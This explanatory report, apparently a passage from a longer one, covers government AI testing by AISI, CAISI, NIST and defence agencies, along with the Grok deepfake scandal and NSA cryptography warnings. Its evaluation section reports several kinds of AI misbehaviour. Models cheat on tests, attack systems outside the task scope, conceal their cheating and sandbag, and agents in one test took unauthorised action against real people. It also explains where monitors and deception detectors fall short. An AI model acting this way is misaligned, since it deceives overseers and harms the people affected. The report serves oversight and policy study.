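The choice of benchmarks explains much of the disagreement. DeepSeek's model was close to the American ones in science and mathematics, and ahead of Opus 4.6 on some of those tests, but far behind in hacking and abstract reasoning. CAISI gives each of the five fields equal weight. Hacking and abstract reasoning had only one benchmark each, so those two results probably affected the total more than any of the three mathematics tests. CAISI also estimated DeepSeek's hacking score from a subset of the tasks.

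CAISI took sensible precautions against bias. It committed to its set of benchmarks in advance, so it couldn't pick the ones that made DeepSeek look bad, and it reproduced one of DeepSeek's published scores to check that it was running the model correctly. It also kept PortBench private, so no developer could train a model on the questions. DeepSeek's model was one point behind Opus 4.6 on the public GPQA-Diamond test but 16 points behind on PortBench. This might mean DeepSeek had tuned its model to well-known tests, or that the model is worse at long programming tasks. Outsiders can't easily tell which, because they can't see PortBench.

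Accounts also differ on whether the gap is growing. Brand and Lambert (2026), in *Latest open artifacts (#21)*, describe CAISI's result as a gap that widens over time. But AISI found that on cyber tasks, the gap between open-weight and closed models had narrowed from the six to ten months it measured for most of 2025. This may be partly because CAISI's chart shows ability, while AISI's figure is in months. If the leading models start improving faster, a constant eight-month lag corresponds to a growing difference in ability.

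This time the cost comparison favoured DeepSeek. DeepSeek V4 Pro was cheaper on five of seven benchmarks than GPT-5.4 mini, the only American model that met CAISI's criteria for a fair comparison. Counting only tasks that both models solved, it ranged from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive. The administration had used the first evaluation to declare American dominance, so CAISI deserves credit for reporting a result in DeepSeek's favour in the second.

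### What can make a finding wrong

Poor elicitation makes a model look weaker than it is. AISI often cannot fine-tune the models it tests, doesn't always build a special scaffold for them, and usually limits how much computing they can use. It allows 2.5 million tokens per task when measuring time horizons and up to 100 million in its cyber ranges, where recent models would probably still improve with more. A well-funded attacker might use far more tokens than either limit on a single valuable target.

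AISI keeps the lower limit partly because its tests have become too easy. GPT-5.5 always solved five of the six longest cyber tasks within the limit and always solved the sixth without it. When a model solves every task, AISI can tell only that its ability is at least at the level of the hardest one, so without the limit it couldn't calculate a time horizon for the newest models. The limit keeps old and new models comparable, but the resulting figures understate what the new ones can do.

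A different problem is that automated graders make mistakes. Testers use AI models as judges because nobody can mark thousands of long answers by hand. Suppose a judge passes 10% of bad protocols and fails 10% of good ones. If half of a model's protocols are good, these errors cancel out and the measured rate is still 50%. If only 5% are good, the measured rate is 14%, nearly three times too high. Grading errors therefore matter most when a dangerous ability is just starting to appear, which is when governments most want an accurate answer. AISI checks its graders against human judgement, but it can try out only a small share of the protocols in a laboratory.

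Models may also cheat on tests. In July 2026, AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reported that every model it had checked for cheating tried to cheat at least some of the time. AISI defines cheating as breaking the rules of a task or going beyond its scope to take a shortcut to the goal. Some models looked for published solutions, and others attacked systems that weren't part of the exercise. In one case, AISI had accidentally set an impossible task, and the model's attempts to access AISI's own test systems set off a security alert.

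Asking the models whether they had cheated didn't work well. They didn't always admit it, and they described what they had done as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often didn't mention the cheating either. AISI uses an AI monitor to find suspicious cases, and its staff read the records of every evaluation it publishes. It says that, to the best of its knowledge, no successful cheating has inflated its published results. Checking takes time, which is short before a release, and it can fail. Cheating significantly affected METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol.

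A test can itself cause harm. Later in 2026, AISI disclosed that agents in a routine cyber evaluation had taken sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations. AISI has since tightened the security of its tests.

Test results can overstate a model's abilities if it cheats, or understate them if it sandbags, meaning that it underperforms on purpose. Models can sandbag when a tester tells them to, sometimes subtly enough to fool an automated monitor. AISI used a monitor to search more than 2,700 records of past tests for unprompted sandbagging. The search found no model that wrote about intending to underperform, but in a few cases models identified the situation as a test and behaved differently.

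This is only weak evidence that sandbagging doesn't happen, because a model could do it without writing down its intention. AISI also tried to detect deception from a model's internal activity. This worked well on small models, but both methods became less accurate on a larger model doing a more complex task, perhaps because deliberate failures look much like ordinary mistakes. Years earlier, detectors in the TrojAI contests had similarly confused sabotaged models with badly trained ones.

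Removing clues from the test environment may help, but it isn't easy. In April 2026 AISI described an experiment with an AI agent in a sealed-off test system. Despite the staff's initial precautions, the agent identified the institute by name and worked out who one of its human operators was.

Even an accurate test result may not carry over to the real world. AISI's cyber ranges imitate small company networks that nobody is defending, and the model starts with a foothold inside. A model that completes one of them might still fail against a bank whose security staff are watching. The tests can also underestimate the risk, since a criminal can work alongside a model and take over where it gets stuck. AISI is building ranges with active defences, which should reduce the first problem but not the second.

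### Can tests establish that a model is safe?

The Ada Lovelace Institute concluded in 2024 that evaluations alone cannot show that a model is safe. It reviewed the research and interviewed 16 experts from AI companies, testing firms, universities and civil society. It argued mainly that safety depends on more than the model. The same model may be harmless in a program that summarises meeting notes and dangerous in one that advises patients, because the users, product design and tools available to the model differ. A laboratory test of the model leaves out most of these factors.

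The institute also worried about who decides what to test. It thought existing evaluations mostly served companies' needs or researchers' curiosity, and that the people affected by AI systems had little say in designing them. Developers could choose the tests that suited them, or train a model on the questions beforehand. Interviewees added that a bad result didn't always change a company's practices or its decision to release a model.

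The Ada Lovelace Institute still wanted governments to invest in testing, alongside incident reporting, monitoring after release and powers to block unsafe products. It considered evaluations most useful for exploring risks, somewhat less useful for investigating a particular company, and least ready to serve as a compulsory safety test before release.

Government testers acknowledge that their methods have limits. AISI warns that its results may not carry over to real use and calls evaluations an imperfect measure of AI's effects. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a request for comments on a draft guide, acknowledged that consistent practices were only starting to emerge. The UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) lists testing alongside research, work with security agencies and regulation of particular uses.

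A test can be useful without proving a model safe. When red-teamers defeat a safeguard, they have shown that it fails, and the developer can fix it. A failed attempt shows only that these people couldn't defeat it in the time they had. Findings of danger are therefore much stronger evidence than reassuring ones, and most of AISI's important findings have been of danger.

AISI has promoted safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe in a particular setting. A developer might argue that its model can't carry out serious cyberattacks, using capability tests as the main evidence. Once a model can pass those tests, the argument no longer works. The developer then has to show that its safeguards, monitoring and limits on access are good enough, and a benchmark score can support only part of that case.

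This partly answers the objection that tests ignore context, but not the complaint that a company can ignore the results. The UK government's factsheet says AISI's findings help companies "make risk‑aware deployment decisions", which leaves those decisions with the companies.

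## Testing models that handle images, speech and video

Nearly all the tests in the previous section give a model text and grade the text it returns. But people also show models photographs, speak to them and ask them for pictures. AISI has run a few tests of how models respond to images and speech, while NIST has worked on distinguishing AI-made media from real media. Around January 2026, people used Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, to make thousands of sexualised images of real people. This is the best-known failure so far, and neither agency's work was designed to catch it.

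### Why a text test isn't enough

A tester checking whether a model can recognise a contaminated laboratory dish can describe the dish in a sentence. With a photograph, lighting, angle and focus also matter, and a model that recognises the dish in a sharp picture may fail on a blurred one. Speech adds accents, hesitation and background noise. Twenty questions in five languages, each both typed and spoken, make 200 test items before the tester varies any of these conditions.

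Grading is also harder. In a hacking exercise, testers can check whether the model found a hidden flag. They have no such check for whether a fake photograph is convincing or whether the person in it looks under 18, so they have to ask people, who may disagree, or use another model and measure its mistakes.

Some harms depend on the medium. A realistic fake nude can humiliate someone in a way a written description usually can't, and a cloned voice can convince a father that his daughter urgently needs money.

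Safeguards that work on text may also miss these harms. "Put her in a bikini" is a harmless request if the picture is a cartoon, but not if it is a photograph of a schoolgirl. A filter that checks only the words would treat both requests the same. The safeguard has to check the words and the picture together, and it may need to check the finished image too.

### Advice from a photograph

People following a written laboratory protocol can get stuck when they don't know how to interpret what they see. AISI built a test from problems a novice would face, such as identifying colonies of bacteria in a petri dish, dealing with contamination and reading test equipment. Each question combines images with text that imitates how a novice would ask for help.

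AISI ran each of three tasks, which it does not identify, 20 times per model and averaged the scores. Human experts scored 42%, 48% and 64% on the tasks. Models outperformed the experts for the first time in mid-2025. Until shortly before then, models had given much worse advice than a novice could get from a PhD student in a relevant laboratory.

This matters for biological weapons because lack of hands-on experience has been one of the obstacles for untrained people. A model that can look at a failed experiment and explain what went wrong removes part of that obstacle. But three tasks are a small sample, however often AISI repeats them. The comparison may also be slightly unfair to the experts, who in a real laboratory could pick up the dish or ask what the novice did the day before. And a test with still images can't show whether a model could watch live video of someone working and catch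 a mistake as it happened.

### Asking a voice whether it is human

AISI's *RealityTest* benchmark, published in June 2026, tests whether models disclose that they are AI when asked. It covers text and speech in English, Spanish, Mandarin, Hindi and French. People who mistake a model for a human may trust its advice too much or tell it things they would otherwise keep private.

The accompanying paper, *RealityTest* (2026), reports a survey of 503 people in the UK. Almost 63% had at some point been unsure whether they were dealing with a person or an AI, mostly in customer service. The researchers then gave 784 people from 49 countries realistic situations, such as a call from a bank or a chat on a dating site, and collected 3,152 questions they would ask to find out whether they were dealing with an AI. The speech group recorded their questions aloud, so the recordings include the pauses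 and uneven delivery that synthetic speech tends to lack.

Only 31% of the responses asked directly. Others asked about the speaker's life ("Are you married?") or requested something an AI might be unable to do, such as a video call. Such requests made up 14.5% of the typed responses and 4.5% of the spoken ones.

The main comparison used only the direct questions, which are the easiest to answer honestly. The researchers gave each model a role, such as customer service agent, without telling it whether to disclose that it was an AI. Another model then graded each answer as a disclosure, an evasion or a claim to be human. Its grades closely matched human grades on a sample of 305 answers.

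| | 17 text models | 6 speech models |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest disclosure rate | 8% | 10% |
| Highest disclosure rate | 92% | 57% |
| Variation explained by the wording of the question | 26% | 37% |
| Variation explained by the choice of model | 18% | 10% |

Four models were tested in both speech and text, and all four disclosed less often in speech, by 1 to 10 percentage points. Speech itself may not be the cause, because the spoken and typed questions came from different people and differed in content. The effect of wording is a more important finding, because a tester who made up a few questions could rank the models quite differently from one who used the public's questions.

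When the researchers also added one sentence, "Never say you are AI", to the instructions of the six best-performing models, disclosure fell to between 3% and 27%. The company running a helpline writes those instructions, so testing the model alone can't show whether callers will get an honest answer. EU rules in force since 2 August 2026 require chatbots to tell people that they are dealing with AI, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). A regulator would have to test the finished service to check compliance.

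*RealityTest* measures what a voice says, but not whether the voice can imitate a particular person, as a fraudster would want. In February 2026, AISI announced a partnership on voice security with ElevenLabs, which makes synthetic voices. AISI's list of posts up to late October includes no test of voice cloning.

### NIST's contest between generators and detectors

NIST launched its GenAI programme in April 2024, building on the detection contests it ran for DARPA's media forensics programme. In GenAI, some teams supply AI-generated material, competing teams try to detect it, and both can improve between rounds.

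The NIST GenAI programme is meant to cover text, images, sound, video and computer code, but the pilot used only text. Iyer, Seo and colleagues (2025), in *2024 NIST GenAI (Pilot Study)*, explain that each generator received a topic and about 25 news articles and had to write a summary of at most 250 words. Detectors received these summaries mixed with human ones and scored each from 0 to 1, with higher scores meaning that AI was more likely to have written it.

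NIST's main measure was again AUC, which here shows how well a detector ranks AI texts above human ones. It also calculated two Brier scores, which measure how far the detector's scores are from the right answers:

- BrierT = average of (1 − *p*)² over the AI texts
- BrierN = average of *p*² over the human texts

Zero is the best possible Brier score and 1 is the worst. Three imaginary detectors, each giving the same score to every text of one kind, show why AUC isn't enough:

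| Score for AI texts | Score for human texts | AUC | BrierT | BrierN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.9 | 0.6 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.36 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |

The detector in the middle row ranks the texts perfectly, but it scores every human text above 0.5. A teacher who treated any score above 0.5 as proof of cheating would therefore accuse every honest student. Iyer and colleagues found several detectors whose scores for human texts were too high for this cutoff to work.

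A generator does well if it brings the detectors' AUC down to about 0.5, the level of random guessing. An AUC below 0.5 means that a detector tends to rate AI texts as more human than texts written by people. NIST (2026) prefers a target of 0.5 for generators because a lower figure reflects a detector's mistakes more than the quality of the writing.

In the first round, NIST wrote the AI summaries itself with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The 50 detector entries had AUCs from about 0.4 to 1, and the best entry separated GPT-4's summaries from human ones perfectly. Detectors generally did better in the two later rounds, although the test material also changed. In the last round, some detectors still identified text from almost every generator, but most failed to identify text from a few generators. In the most extreme pairing, the AUC was 0.008, which means the detector almost always rated the AI text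 as more human than the human text.

A school or newspaper can't rely on a detector's average score, because how well the detector performs depends on which generator the writer used. The pilot covered only news summaries written entirely by a person or entirely by AI, so it can't show how well detectors work on a student's essay that a chatbot has polished.

NIST has moved more slowly on other media. In March 2025, it published a plan for testing image detectors on a mixture of AI images, photographs and film frames (NIST, 2025). Teams may not look at the test images or train on them, and one measure is the share of AI images a detector catches while wrongly flagging 10% of the genuine ones. In October 2026, NIST still listed that year's image and audio challenges as upcoming. The two challenges it listed as ongoing were for text and image watermarks. It announced none for video on its main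 page, although it had tested detectors of doctored video years earlier.

The 2026 text challenge tests more than detection. A new group of participants, called prompters, writes instructions that make a model produce either accurate accounts or false but believable ones. Detectors must also predict what share of the public would believe each text. Measuring believability comes closer to the harm that worries governments, since a convincing lie may do more damage than an obviously artificial one. A similar test for fake photographs would be valuable, but NIST has not announced one.

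### What a watermark can prove

A watermark is a hidden signal that the generator leaves in its output, which removes some of the guesswork from detection. In a simple scheme for images, the generator makes tiny changes to the pixels that encode 32 bits, each a one or a zero. The detector reads 32 bits from any picture it receives and reports a watermark if at least 28 match the expected pattern.

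In an unmarked picture, each bit has a 50% chance of matching. The chance that 28 or more match is about 1 in 100,000, so false alarms are rare. But if someone edits marked pictures so that each bit has a 20% chance of flipping, the detector will recognise only about one in five of them.

A detected watermark is good evidence that a picture came from a particular generator, unless a forger has copied the mark onto a genuine photograph. The absence of a watermark is much weaker evidence that a picture is real, because cropping and compression can damage the mark. Researchers have also developed stronger attacks, such as having a second AI model redraw the picture, and people who run an open-weight generator themselves can often switch the watermark off.

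EU law nevertheless requires developers to mark synthetic sound, images, video and text in a machine-readable form, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *The 2026 revision of the AI Act*. Systems on the market before 2 August 2026 had until 2 December to comply. NIST launched its watermark challenge only in October, so the European duty took effect before the challenge could measure how well such marks survive editing.

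Marking AI-generated content will probably help most with people who aren't trying to deceive anyone, such as a newspaper that wants to label its illustrations. It does little for the victim of a sexual deepfake, who is harmed even if everyone knows the picture is fake.

### The Grok images

In late 2025, users of the social network X found that they could ask Grok to undress people in photographs. Some of the victims were children. The research group AI Forensics studied Grok's output between 25 December and 1 January. Computer Weekly reports that 53% of the images showed people in "minimal attire", and that 81% of those people appeared to be women. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) cites research by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, that put the number of child sexual abuse images at 23,000 or more.

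Ofcom, the British communications regulator, contacted X on 5 January. On 12 January, it opened a formal investigation under the Online Safety Act, which requires platforms to protect people from illegal content (Ofcom, 2026). X announced three days later that it had stopped the Grok account from making intimate images of people. But IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported in June that such images were still on Grok's platform. Ofcom was still publishing updates on its investigation in October.

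Ofcom acknowledged in February that the Act does not fully cover chatbots. The Act deals mainly with services where users share content with each other, so it applies more clearly to Grok's account on X than to a chatbot that someone uses alone, even if both produce the same picture.

The European Commission opened an investigation into X under the Digital Services Act, which requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks of their services. Vergnolle found that X had not assessed Grok in any of its three annual risk reports. In one report, X had rated the spread of child abuse material as a low risk. The investigation was still open in early December 2026.

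By then the EU had also passed a ban on AI systems that make child abuse images or sexual images of people without their consent. The Law Society of Ireland's *EU bodies agree ban on ‘nudification’ apps* (2026) explains that it covers both systems built for this purpose and systems sold without reasonable measures to prevent it. The second group could include a general-purpose tool like Grok. The Commission's original proposal of November 2025 did not contain the ban. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* says the Council of the EU and the European Parliament each added a version the following spring. The ban took effect on 2 December 2026.

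Vergnolle doubts that Europe needed another law when it had not finished enforcing the Digital Services Act. This is a fair criticism of the Commission's speed, but that Act applies to platforms, while the new ban also covers a small company that sells an undressing app and has no social network.

### Would a test have caught it?

None of the official tests described so far would have covered Grok's image editing. AISI's published safeguard tests concentrate on requests such as help with biological weapons. CAISI focuses on national security, and signed its agreement with xAI four months after the scandal. NIST's image contest would measure whether a picture looks real, so a generator that fulfills requests to undress anyone could still score very well.

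For images of adults, the missing test is easy to design and needs no rare expertise or classified information. A tester could collect photographs of consenting volunteers, ask the system in many different ways to undress them, and count how often it complies.

Testing whether a model will produce sexual images of children is legally much harder, because making such an image is a crime even if the purpose is to check a safeguard. In November 2025 the UK government proposed legislation to let ministers authorise developers and child-protection organisations to run these tests. The legislation also covers testing a model's protections against extreme pornography and intimate images made without consent. It was not yet in force when the Grok images spread. As first proposed, it allowed testing but did not require it, so a developer with weak safeguards could decline to take part.

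In December 2025, AISI described how it was working with government and outside experts to prevent AI-generated child abuse images. It has not published results showing how often leading image generators produce them.

Even a good test might not have prevented the scandal. Vergnolle argues that xAI had removed Grok's safeguards or never built them, in pursuit of speed, edginess and market value. She cites a report that Grok's safety team had only two or three people for most of 2025. If she is right, a test would mainly have shown xAI a weakness it had chosen to accept. To prevent the scandal, someone outside the company would have needed the power to delay the feature.

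British law already required platforms to update their risk assessments before making significant changes to their services. Ofcom is examining whether X did so, according to SCL's *Ofcom launches investigation into X over Grok sexualised imagery* (2026). But platforms carry out these assessments themselves, and Ofcom began investigating only after the sexualised images from Grok had spread. A stronger rule would require platforms to test image-editing features on a standard set of requests and give the regulator the results before launch.

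### Models that control computers and robots

Some models can operate a computer by viewing the screen and moving the pointer, which creates new ways to attack them. For example, an attacker could hide an instruction in a picture on a web page, where a text-only filter would miss it.

Official testers have studied AI agents extensively, but mostly agents that work through text, as in AISI's cyber tests. AISI's trends report relies on research by METR for evidence that models are also improving at visual computer use. The international network's joint exercise on agents covered fraud and leaks of sensitive information. These risks also matter for models that control computers, but an agent can be tested for both without being shown a screen.

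Robots have received even less attention. AISI's posts up to late October 2026 include tests of hacking, persuasion and biological design tools, but none of a model that controls a robot. Such tests would be slow and expensive. AISI can run the same hacking exercise on ten copies of a simulated network, but testers have to return a real robot to the same position before each run, and it may break something or hurt someone. A simulated robot would be cheaper to test, but a model that handles simulated objects safely might still drop a real pan of boiling water.

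## How defence, intelligence and cybersecurity agencies changed their priorities

Unlike AISI and CAISI, which test models that other people will use, armed forces and intelligence agencies want to use the models themselves, sometimes where a mistake could kill someone or reveal a secret. They also protect networks from attackers who have similar models, and in the United States they have taken on part of the job of judging how dangerous new models are. These jobs can conflict, because skill at breaking into computers makes a model more dangerous to the public and more useful to a spy agency.

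### Chatbots for the Pentagon

In August 2023, the US deputy secretary of defence set up Task Force Lima to work out what the department should do with generative AI, particularly large language models. The task force was part of the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), which leads the department's AI work. DefenseScoop reports that it sorted the uses it had collected into 15 areas. Some were military, such as command and decision support, and others were office work, such as managing finances or medical information.

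The CDAO's *Task Force Lima Executive Summary* (2024) describes these uses enthusiastically but also reports obstacles. The models made up facts, had security weaknesses and could not explain their answers, and testers had few good techniques for checking them. Even the most advanced trials were short of computing power. The summary gives no scores for any model, so outsiders can't tell how often the chatbots made mistakes.

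The task force also worried that staff could leak secrets by pasting work into commercial chatbots, so it wanted to expand the department's own experimental chatbots, NIPRGPT and CamoGPT. A harder problem is "classification by aggregation", in which unclassified facts become classified when combined. A chatbot with access to unclassified fuel orders, leave calendars and shipping schedules might infer when a unit is about to deploy, a risk that checking each document separately would not reveal.

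In December 2024, the CDAO closed the task force and replaced it with the AI Rapid Capabilities Cell, which it runs with the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon's Silicon Valley office. The cell runs quick experiments with commercial models and, according to the CDAO's *AI Rapid Capabilities Cell*, also invests in tools for testing them. In July 2025, the department signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. These limits don't show how much the department has spent.

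Task Force Lima wanted quick trials but advised leaders to deploy the models only where they suited the job. Eighteen months later, the emphasis was more clearly on speed. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on 5 June, directs agencies to make the most advanced models broadly available to national security staff "without delay". Agencies had 120 days to revise their buying procedures so that these staff would no longer have worse models than the public.

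### Acceptance tests for a product that keeps changing

Before armed forces accept a piece of equipment, they check that it does what the contract requires. Suppose a contract says that software for spotting vehicles in aerial photographs must fail on fewer than 1% of them. A tester picks 299 photographs at random, and the software gets every one right. Software that failed exactly 1% of the time would manage this only about one time in twenty:

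0.99^299 ≈ 0.05

The tester can therefore be about 95% confident that the software meets the requirement. But the calculation assumes that every photograph has a right answer, that the test photographs resemble the ones the software will process in use, and that nobody changes the software afterwards.

A chatbot for staff officers can break all these assumptions. An officer's request for a supply plan may have several good answers. As with any general-purpose model, no sample of questions covers everything people will ask, and the supplier may replace the model a month after the test.

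Agents are even harder to test, because the tester also has to check the steps they take. An agent that orders the right amount of fuel should fail the test if it opened files it had no permission to read.

Task Force Lima's approach was to keep testing models throughout their use and to put test teams inside the pilot projects. It found that the US Defense Department's procurement system made this difficult because it was designed for hardware. The process for approving software to run on military networks was also too slow for the security problems generative AI creates.

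The White House memorandum deals with changes to models partly through contracts. Agencies must ensure that no company can disable a system they depend on, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. This requirement is mainly about military control, a sensitive subject after the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over limits on military use of its models. It should also help testers, since the model in use will be the one that passed the test. But an agency that takes months to approve each update will be using an old model, possibly with flaws that the supplier has already fixed.

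The memorandum also includes plans for a test range for national security uses, if Congress funds it. It defines the qualities that agencies should look for. "Reliability" means performing as required under given conditions, which is what the test with 299 photographs measures. "Robustness" means continuing to perform in varied circumstances, including ones outside the intended conditions. Robustness is closer to what a commander needs to know about a chatbot, but the memorandum sets no pass mark for either quality.

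Tests of a model's judgement in foreign policy are at an earlier stage. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, complained that the White House's 2025 AI Action Plan left foreign policy off its list of fields that need test environments. CSIS's *AI Benchmarking and the Future of Foreign Policy* proposes tests of how models handle escalation, negotiation and economic pressure, and of whether their advice changes with the language of the question.

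CSIS researchers had already tested seven models on 400 scenarios written by experts. Qwen2 72B, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 8B gave significantly more escalatory advice than GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. CSIS also found that small models behaved differently from large ones, which matters because armed forces may need models that run on modest equipment in the field.

All seven models are now old, so the ranking is of little use to a buyer. Their advice on a crisis in the Taiwan Strait also can't be marked right or wrong, because specialists disagree about whether restraint would prevent a war or invite an attack. The benchmark only measures what models tend to recommend. A minister can use it to see that two models would give different advice, but not to decide which advice is better.

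### Protecting networks and models

The National Security Agency (NSA) intercepts foreign communications and helps protect the US government's most sensitive networks. On 28 September 2023 its director, Paul Nakasone, announced an AI Security Center that would bring together the agency's existing AI security work. According to MeriTalk's *NSA Launching New AI Security Center*, the centre would draw on foreign intelligence, contribute to evaluation methods and help companies understand threats to their intellectual property. Helping companies in this way was a change of priorities, because the agency was offering to protect commercial products it did not own.

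Two months later, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published voluntary guidelines for secure AI development, which agencies from 18 countries endorsed. The guidelines cover the design, development, deployment and operation of AI systems. Much of the advice applies to any software, such as knowing where components come from, controlling who can access them and keeping records of use. The guidelines also address attacks specific to AI, such as corrupting a model's training data or hiding instructions in text that the model will read.

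Hidden instructions became a more serious problem once companies started building agents, because a hijacked agent can send emails or delete files as well as produce bad text. In December 2025 the NCSC warned that developers may never eliminate the problem, because a language model does not reliably separate the instructions it should follow from the material it is processing. It is safer to limit what an agent can do if someone hijacks it. Agencies have also begun to plan for failures that do occur. In October 2026, the NSA joined CAISI and other agencies in publishing advice on how organisations should prepare for and manage AI incidents (NSA, 2026).

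The June memorandum requires the AI Security Center and several departments to offer developers more direct help, such as threat intelligence, joint red-teaming, assistance with vetting staff and better protection for data centres. One stated aim is to stop rivals from copying American models through "malicious distillation". The White House compares some of this help to the support arms manufacturers already receive.

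AI has also become more prominent in the NSA's structure. In September 2026, *Thorough reorganization at NSA will create five 'mission centers'* (Matishak, 2026) reported that the agency was replacing its directorates with centres for China, cybersecurity, AI, combat support and global intelligence. Matishak's sources said the purpose was to get intelligence to battlefields faster, but they did not know what would happen to the Cybersecurity Collaboration Center, which houses the AI Security Center. The AI Security Center has since become the Super Intelligence Security Center, in line with the government's new term for AI, which some experts consider more aspirational than accurate (Terrill, 2026, *What AI’s rebrand to ‘super intelligence’ means for the Pentagon*).

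### The cryptography warnings of December 2026

Banks, browsers and armed forces rely on public-key cryptography, which uses mathematical problems that are easy to set but, as far as anyone knows, extremely hard to solve. A large enough quantum computer could solve some of them, so NIST has published "post-quantum" standards based on different problems. The NSA was already pressing for the adoption of these standards when it announced new measures on 30 September 2026 to protect national security systems from quantum computers (NSA, 2026).

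On 2 December the NSA (2026) gave another reason to hurry when it disclosed that frontier AI companies had told the government about discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use". It urged operators of national security systems to speed up the switch to quantum-resistant encryption immediately. It said they should list every place where they use vulnerable cryptography and require the new algorithms in anything they buy. Equipment whose built-in cryptography is difficult to update should come first, it said, because replacing it may be the only remedy later. The agency had already set a deadline of 1 January for its own suite of approved algorithms (Otto, 2026, *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*).

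The same day, the NSA and two other US agencies jointly reassured the public that the discoveries put few people at risk for now. The two messages are compatible, although *Confused by warnings?* (Kobie, 2026) presents them as a disagreement. Spies can store encrypted messages now and read them later. If a secret must last *x* years and the switch will take *y* years, the last secrets sent under the old system must stay safe until *x* + *y* years from now. If *x* is 15 and *y* is 4, an attack that becomes practical in 18 years would still come too soon.

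British officials confirmed the discovery on 3 December. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) reports that Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, told journalists it was new, valid and related to algorithms in current use. The NCSC had learned of it from its American partner through classified channels. Whitehouse did not expect criminals to be able to exploit it. The NCSC kept its timetable for organisations to move their highest-priority systems by the end of 2030, and Whitehouse stressed that the deadlines were not optional. About 70% of British internet traffic already has post-quantum protection.

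Whitehouse also had to clear up confusion about four papers that Anthropic had published on 30 November on the mathematics behind the new standards. One paper describes a way for a quantum computer to attack the standards. Martin (2026) explains in *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* that this attack would need more operations than there are atoms in the universe. The attack is unrelated to the weaknesses that worried the NSA.

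The companies identified themselves on 5 December. In a joint statement with OpenAI, Anthropic (2026) said that researchers at each company had separately found weaknesses in the underlying mathematics while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards. Both companies now plan to move their systems to those standards by the first half of 2027 instead of several years from now.

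Neither the companies nor the agencies have disclosed which algorithms are weak, how much easier they are to break than people thought, or whether an attacker would need a quantum computer. The companies are also withholding their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries. A hospital therefore can't tell which of its systems are exposed and has to treat all its older public-key cryptography as suspect.

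This secrecy is reasonable for now, because publishing the details would help attackers before most organisations could switch. But two companies found weaknesses independently within a few months, so others probably can too. CAISI estimated that DeepSeek was about eight months behind. That estimate is only a rough guide here because it compared released models, but it suggests that a foreign developer could make similar discoveries well before 2030.

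The episode also exposes a gap in official testing. In a capture-the-flag exercise, the tester knows where the flag is, but testers can't plant a mathematical weakness that nobody has discovered. A test for this ability has to have the model examine real cryptography and have experts check whatever it finds. The companies ran such tests themselves, and the government knows about the results because the companies chose to report them.

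### Who should judge the models?

President Biden's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) divided the testing of frontier models between civilian and security agencies. The Commerce Department's institute, now CAISI, was to be the main contact for developers and lead the unclassified tests. The Energy Department would assess nuclear risks, and the NSA would run classified tests of models' ability to help with cyberattacks. All testing of companies' models was voluntary. Agencies could still evaluate models for their own purposes, such as deciding whether to buy one.

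After Trump won the election two weeks later, Shaw (2025) noted in *The National Security Memo on AI* that Trump could rescind the memorandum on his first day in office. He revoked Biden's executive order on AI that day but left the memorandum in force for more than 16 months, until NSPM-11 replaced it.

| Subject | October 2024 memorandum | June 2026 memorandum |
|---|---|---|
| Unclassified tests before release | Commerce Department | No agency named |
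| Nuclear risks | Energy Department | No agency named |
| Cyberattacks | Classified tests by the NSA | No separate assignment |
| Test methods for national security | Several agencies, each in its own field | Defence secretary, through the NSA's director, and the director of national intelligence |
| Privacy and discrimination | Part of unclassified testing, where appropriate | General duties to protect privacy and civil liberties, but no tests of them before release |

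The new memorandum has a classified annex, which may contain assignments that the public can't see. Classified testing has continued through the interagency taskforce TRAINS and CAISI's agreements with developers. Executive Order 14409 also gave the NSA separate powers over models with strong cyber abilities. But Trump did not address the memorandum to the commerce secretary, and it does not mention CAISI. The standard test methods were due in early October, and officials will publish them only "where appropriate".

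Involving security agencies makes sense because they have the classified knowledge needed to grade answers about weapons and know what attackers can already do. AISI can report that a model completed a 32-step simulated attack, but the NSA may know whether foreign hackers already do the same thing faster without AI. If they do, the model is less of a threat than it appears from its score. Security agencies can also act on a finding without publishing it, as the NSA did in December when it told operators what to replace but kept the weaknesses secret.

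Outsiders can't repeat a classified test or question how the agency interpreted it. Civilian testers also keep many findings private, but AISI publishes its methods and many of its overall results, so other researchers can find mistakes in them.

Being both customer and judge is a more serious problem, but only for some kinds of test. A buyer has good reason to find out whether a chatbot makes up facts, because its own staff will suffer if it does. Its interests are different when it tests whether a model is too dangerous to release. An agency with its own hackers may value a model's ability to break into networks, and may want to keep that ability available and secret. It may also be lenient with a supplier it depends on, or harsh with one it has quarrelled with. The June memorandum adds to this pressure by requiring agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its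 policies, although agencies can grant temporary exceptions.

Civil liberties groups doubt that the agencies will restrain themselves. EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) argues that the memorandum's support for constitutional rights and privacy is only nominal. This criticism is more about how agencies use AI than how they test it, but agencies are unlikely to test thoroughly for harms they care little about.

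The NSA deserves some credit for warning people about the cryptographic weaknesses. It breaks foreign codes as well as protecting American ones, so it had a motive to stay silent and exploit the weaknesses itself. It could still use them against foreign governments that are slow to switch, and nobody without access to classified information would know.
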